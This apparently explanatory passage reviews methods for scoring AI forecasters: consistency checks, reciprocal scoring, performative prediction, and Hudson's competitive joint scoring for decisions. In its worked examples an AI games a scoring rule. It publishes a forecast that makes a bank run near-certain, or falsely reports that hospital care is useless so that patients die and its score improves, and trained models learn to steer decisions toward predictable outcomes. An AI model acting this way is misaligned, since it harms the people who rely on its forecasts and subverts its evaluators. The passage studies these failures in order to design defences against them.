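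Paleka and colleagues have also published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that settle in 2028. Researchers can then see whether the more consistent systems were better at forecasting several years ahead.

#### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues proposed another approach, reciprocal scoring, in 2021. Two groups of forecasters answer the same question, and the organiser rewards each person for predicting the other group's median answer. Like proxy scoring, this works even if the question never resolves. Forecasters have good reason to look for the truth if they can't communicate and they expect the other group to look for it too.

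*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews two studies of reciprocal scoring. In one, the researchers randomly assigned people to be scored reciprocally, scored with an ordinary proper scoring rule, or not scored at all. Reciprocal scoring produced significantly more accurate forecasts than no scoring. It did slightly worse than the proper scoring rule, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The two scored groups also spent similar amounts of time and consulted similar numbers of sources. But the experiment was closer to proxy scoring than to the full two-group version of reciprocal scoring. The other study used a question whose outcome nobody can observe, so it showed how to run the method but not whether the answers were right.

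Reciprocal scoring may work less well for AI systems, because two models with similar training can predict each other's answers very accurately while making the same mistakes. The method also shares proxy scoring's bias against rare knowledge.

Some evidence links skill at predicting other people's views to particular beliefs, but not to accuracy. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100 and predicted what others would say. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted others' views put the risk at 0.4%, while the fifth who did worst put it at 7%. Among subject experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that the best predictors understood the opposing arguments and still thought the risk was low. But people with typical views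 may simply find it easier to guess what others think.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Proper scoring rules usually rest on the assumption that a forecast can't affect the event it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. The assumption becomes less realistic as more people rely on a forecaster.

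Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the chance of a run on a bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI says p, the chance of a run becomes

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

| AI's forecast | Chance of a run after publication | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
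|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Three of these forecasts are honest, meaning they are still correct after people read them. Two of the honest ones, 10% and 90%, get the same score, so the Brier score gives the AI no reason to prefer the one that probably saves the bank. A forecast of 100% gets the best score of all, so an AI that chose its forecast by score would make a bank run almost certain.

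The problem can arise even if there is only one honest forecast. Suppose an event's chance is 30% plus half of the AI's forecast. The honest forecast is 60%, with an expected Brier score of 0.24. Forecasting 100% raises the event's chance to 80% and improves the expected score to 0.20. A forecaster that influences events can therefore improve its score by making them more predictable.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule has this weakness in some cases, and that under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. If there is a limit on how strongly a forecast can affect the answer to a yes/no question, an organiser can design a scoring rule that keeps the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as they like. This is impossible for questions with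 more than two outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) studies a model in which the user can also audit forecasts, and constructs a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate.

Whether a real AI would learn to manipulate outcomes depends on its training. Training on past events gives it no practice, because its forecasts can't change them. But once people act on its forecasts, it might still look for the answer with the best expected score, taking into account how that answer would affect the outcome. Competition can have a similar effect even if the AI doesn't plan anything. If customers keep choosing whichever system scores best in live use, they will favour systems whose forecasts happen to be self-fulfilling. An organiser can reduce this risk by ranking systems on forecasts that stay secret until the questions are resolved.

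### Making two forecasters compete over a decision

A decision maker can also ask predictors what would happen under each option, so that each forecast is conditional on the decision. This gives predictors a new reason to lie, because nobody can check the forecasts for options that the decision maker rejects.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that uses an AI's forecasts to decide whether to give a type of patient extra care, which would reduce their death rate from 90% to 20%. If the AI reports this honestly, the hospital gives the care, and the AI's expected Brier score (lower is better) is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the AI instead says that 95% will die even with extra care, the hospital withholds it. The AI's forecast of 90% without care is then correct, and its expected score improves to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, even though more patients die.

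In 2010, Othman and Sandholm proved that when there is one forecaster and the decision maker always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this. The decision maker can prevent it by choosing partly at random, with some chance of taking every option, because any false forecast might then be tested. But a hospital can't commit to withholding life-saving care at random.

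Hudson's solution is to use two forecasters and give each its own score minus the other's, as in Metaculus's head-to-head score. If a decision makes the outcome easier to predict, both forecasters benefit equally and the difference between their scores stays the same, so neither can gain by steering the hospital towards predictable deaths. When the two disagree about an option, the hospital believes the more favourable forecast.

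The proof shows that one of the forecasters can always score better than the other by correcting a harmful lie. Suppose both say that 95% of patients will die with extra care. The hospital then withholds the care, and the forecasters' scores are equal. If one switches to the honest 20%, the hospital believes it and gives the care. The honest forecaster then beats the other by an average of 0.75², or about 0.56.

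Suppose instead that both forecasters say only 10% will die without extra care, and the hospital again withholds it. One forecaster can switch to the honest 90% and win by an average of 0.8², or 0.64. The switch doesn't change the decision, because the hospital still believes the other forecaster. In any stable situation, therefore, the hospital makes the best choice and both forecasters are honest about its result.

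The predictors may still be wrong about rejected options, within limits. The method also works with many options. A decision maker can find the best of 1,000 in about ten comparisons by repeatedly dividing the options into two groups and asking which group is better. Hudson proves that no other type of scoring rule that treats outcomes alike can give the same guarantee.

#### When one forecaster knows more

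The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities for every option. Suppose instead that both know 20% of patients will die under treatment A, but only the stronger forecaster knows that 30% will die under treatment B. The weaker one believes 80% will. If the stronger forecaster says 19% for B, the hospital will choose B. The stronger forecaster is then off by 11 percentage points and the weaker by 50, so the stronger wins by an average of 0.50² − 0.11², or about 0.24. It would have gained no lead if the hospital had chosen A, so it gets a better relative score by sending patients to the worse treatment.

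The method needs an equally good rival, which is awkward for a plan that begins by finding the strongest AI. Hudson deals with this in experiments by making a model compete with a copy of itself. The two copies have the same knowledge but also make the same mistakes. They might cooperate if training had given them a common aim besides winning.

#### What the experiments found

Hudson tested zero-sum scoring on simulated decisions with eight options and eight possible outcomes. For comparison, Hudson trained some models with an ordinary score while their forecasts influenced the decision. These models learned to steer the decision maker towards predictable options, so they became more accurate about the chosen option but less accurate about the options as a whole. The decision maker's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and results both kept improving.

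Another experiment began with models that had already learned to manipulate. Hudson made two slightly different versions of the same model compete, which reduced the manipulation faster and further than training on decisions that the model couldn't influence. The method therefore worked despite small differences between the versions. But the simulations were very simple, and Hudson says the method still needs tests in more complex settings, especially with real data.

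A decision maker who can put a number on how well things turned out can instead reward a single expert in proportion to that number. Oesterheld and Conitzer showed in 2020 that this gives the expert reason to recommend the best option. Hudson objects that people often can't specify everything they value, and that some outcomes could change their values or their ability to report them. Hudson's own method doesn't require people to score outcomes, but they must choose between whole sets of forecasts, which may be just as hard for a complicated decision.

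### A checklist for consulting an AI forecaster

Someone who is thinking of relying on an AI forecaster can work through these questions, preferably before seeing its answer.

1. How many similar questions has it answered? Count only settled questions on a related subject, over a similar period and with a similar chance of happening. Hundreds of forecasts about next month's elections are weak evidence about a treaty in the 2030s.
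2. Who kept the record? A live test run by someone other than the developer is better than a list of successes on the developer's website.
3. Who benefits from a particular answer? If the developer does, ask a system from a company with different interests as well.
4. How accurate does the forecast need to be? If a project costs $1 million and success is worth $20 million, it is worth funding when the chance of success is above 5%. Forecasts of 7% and 8.8% then lead to the same decision, so there is no need to find out which is better.
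5. Does the question ask about the effect of the decision? If it only asks what usually happens when people make that decision, the answer may reflect the circumstances in which they make it.
6. Do the answers to related questions agree? Ask for the chance that the event won't happen, and for the chance of each step towards it. Use separate conversations so that the system can't match its earlier answers.
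7. Which events in the next few months would make the outcome more likely? Ask the system to forecast those too, and see how it does. For the treaty, one might be whether the two governments open formal talks.
8. Could the forecast change the outcome? If so, keep it private where possible, and find out whether the system earned its record on forecasts that people were acting on.
9. Can the decision be reversed? If it can, act on the forecast in a small way first. If it can't, and the system has no record on similar questions, treat its answer as one opinion among several.
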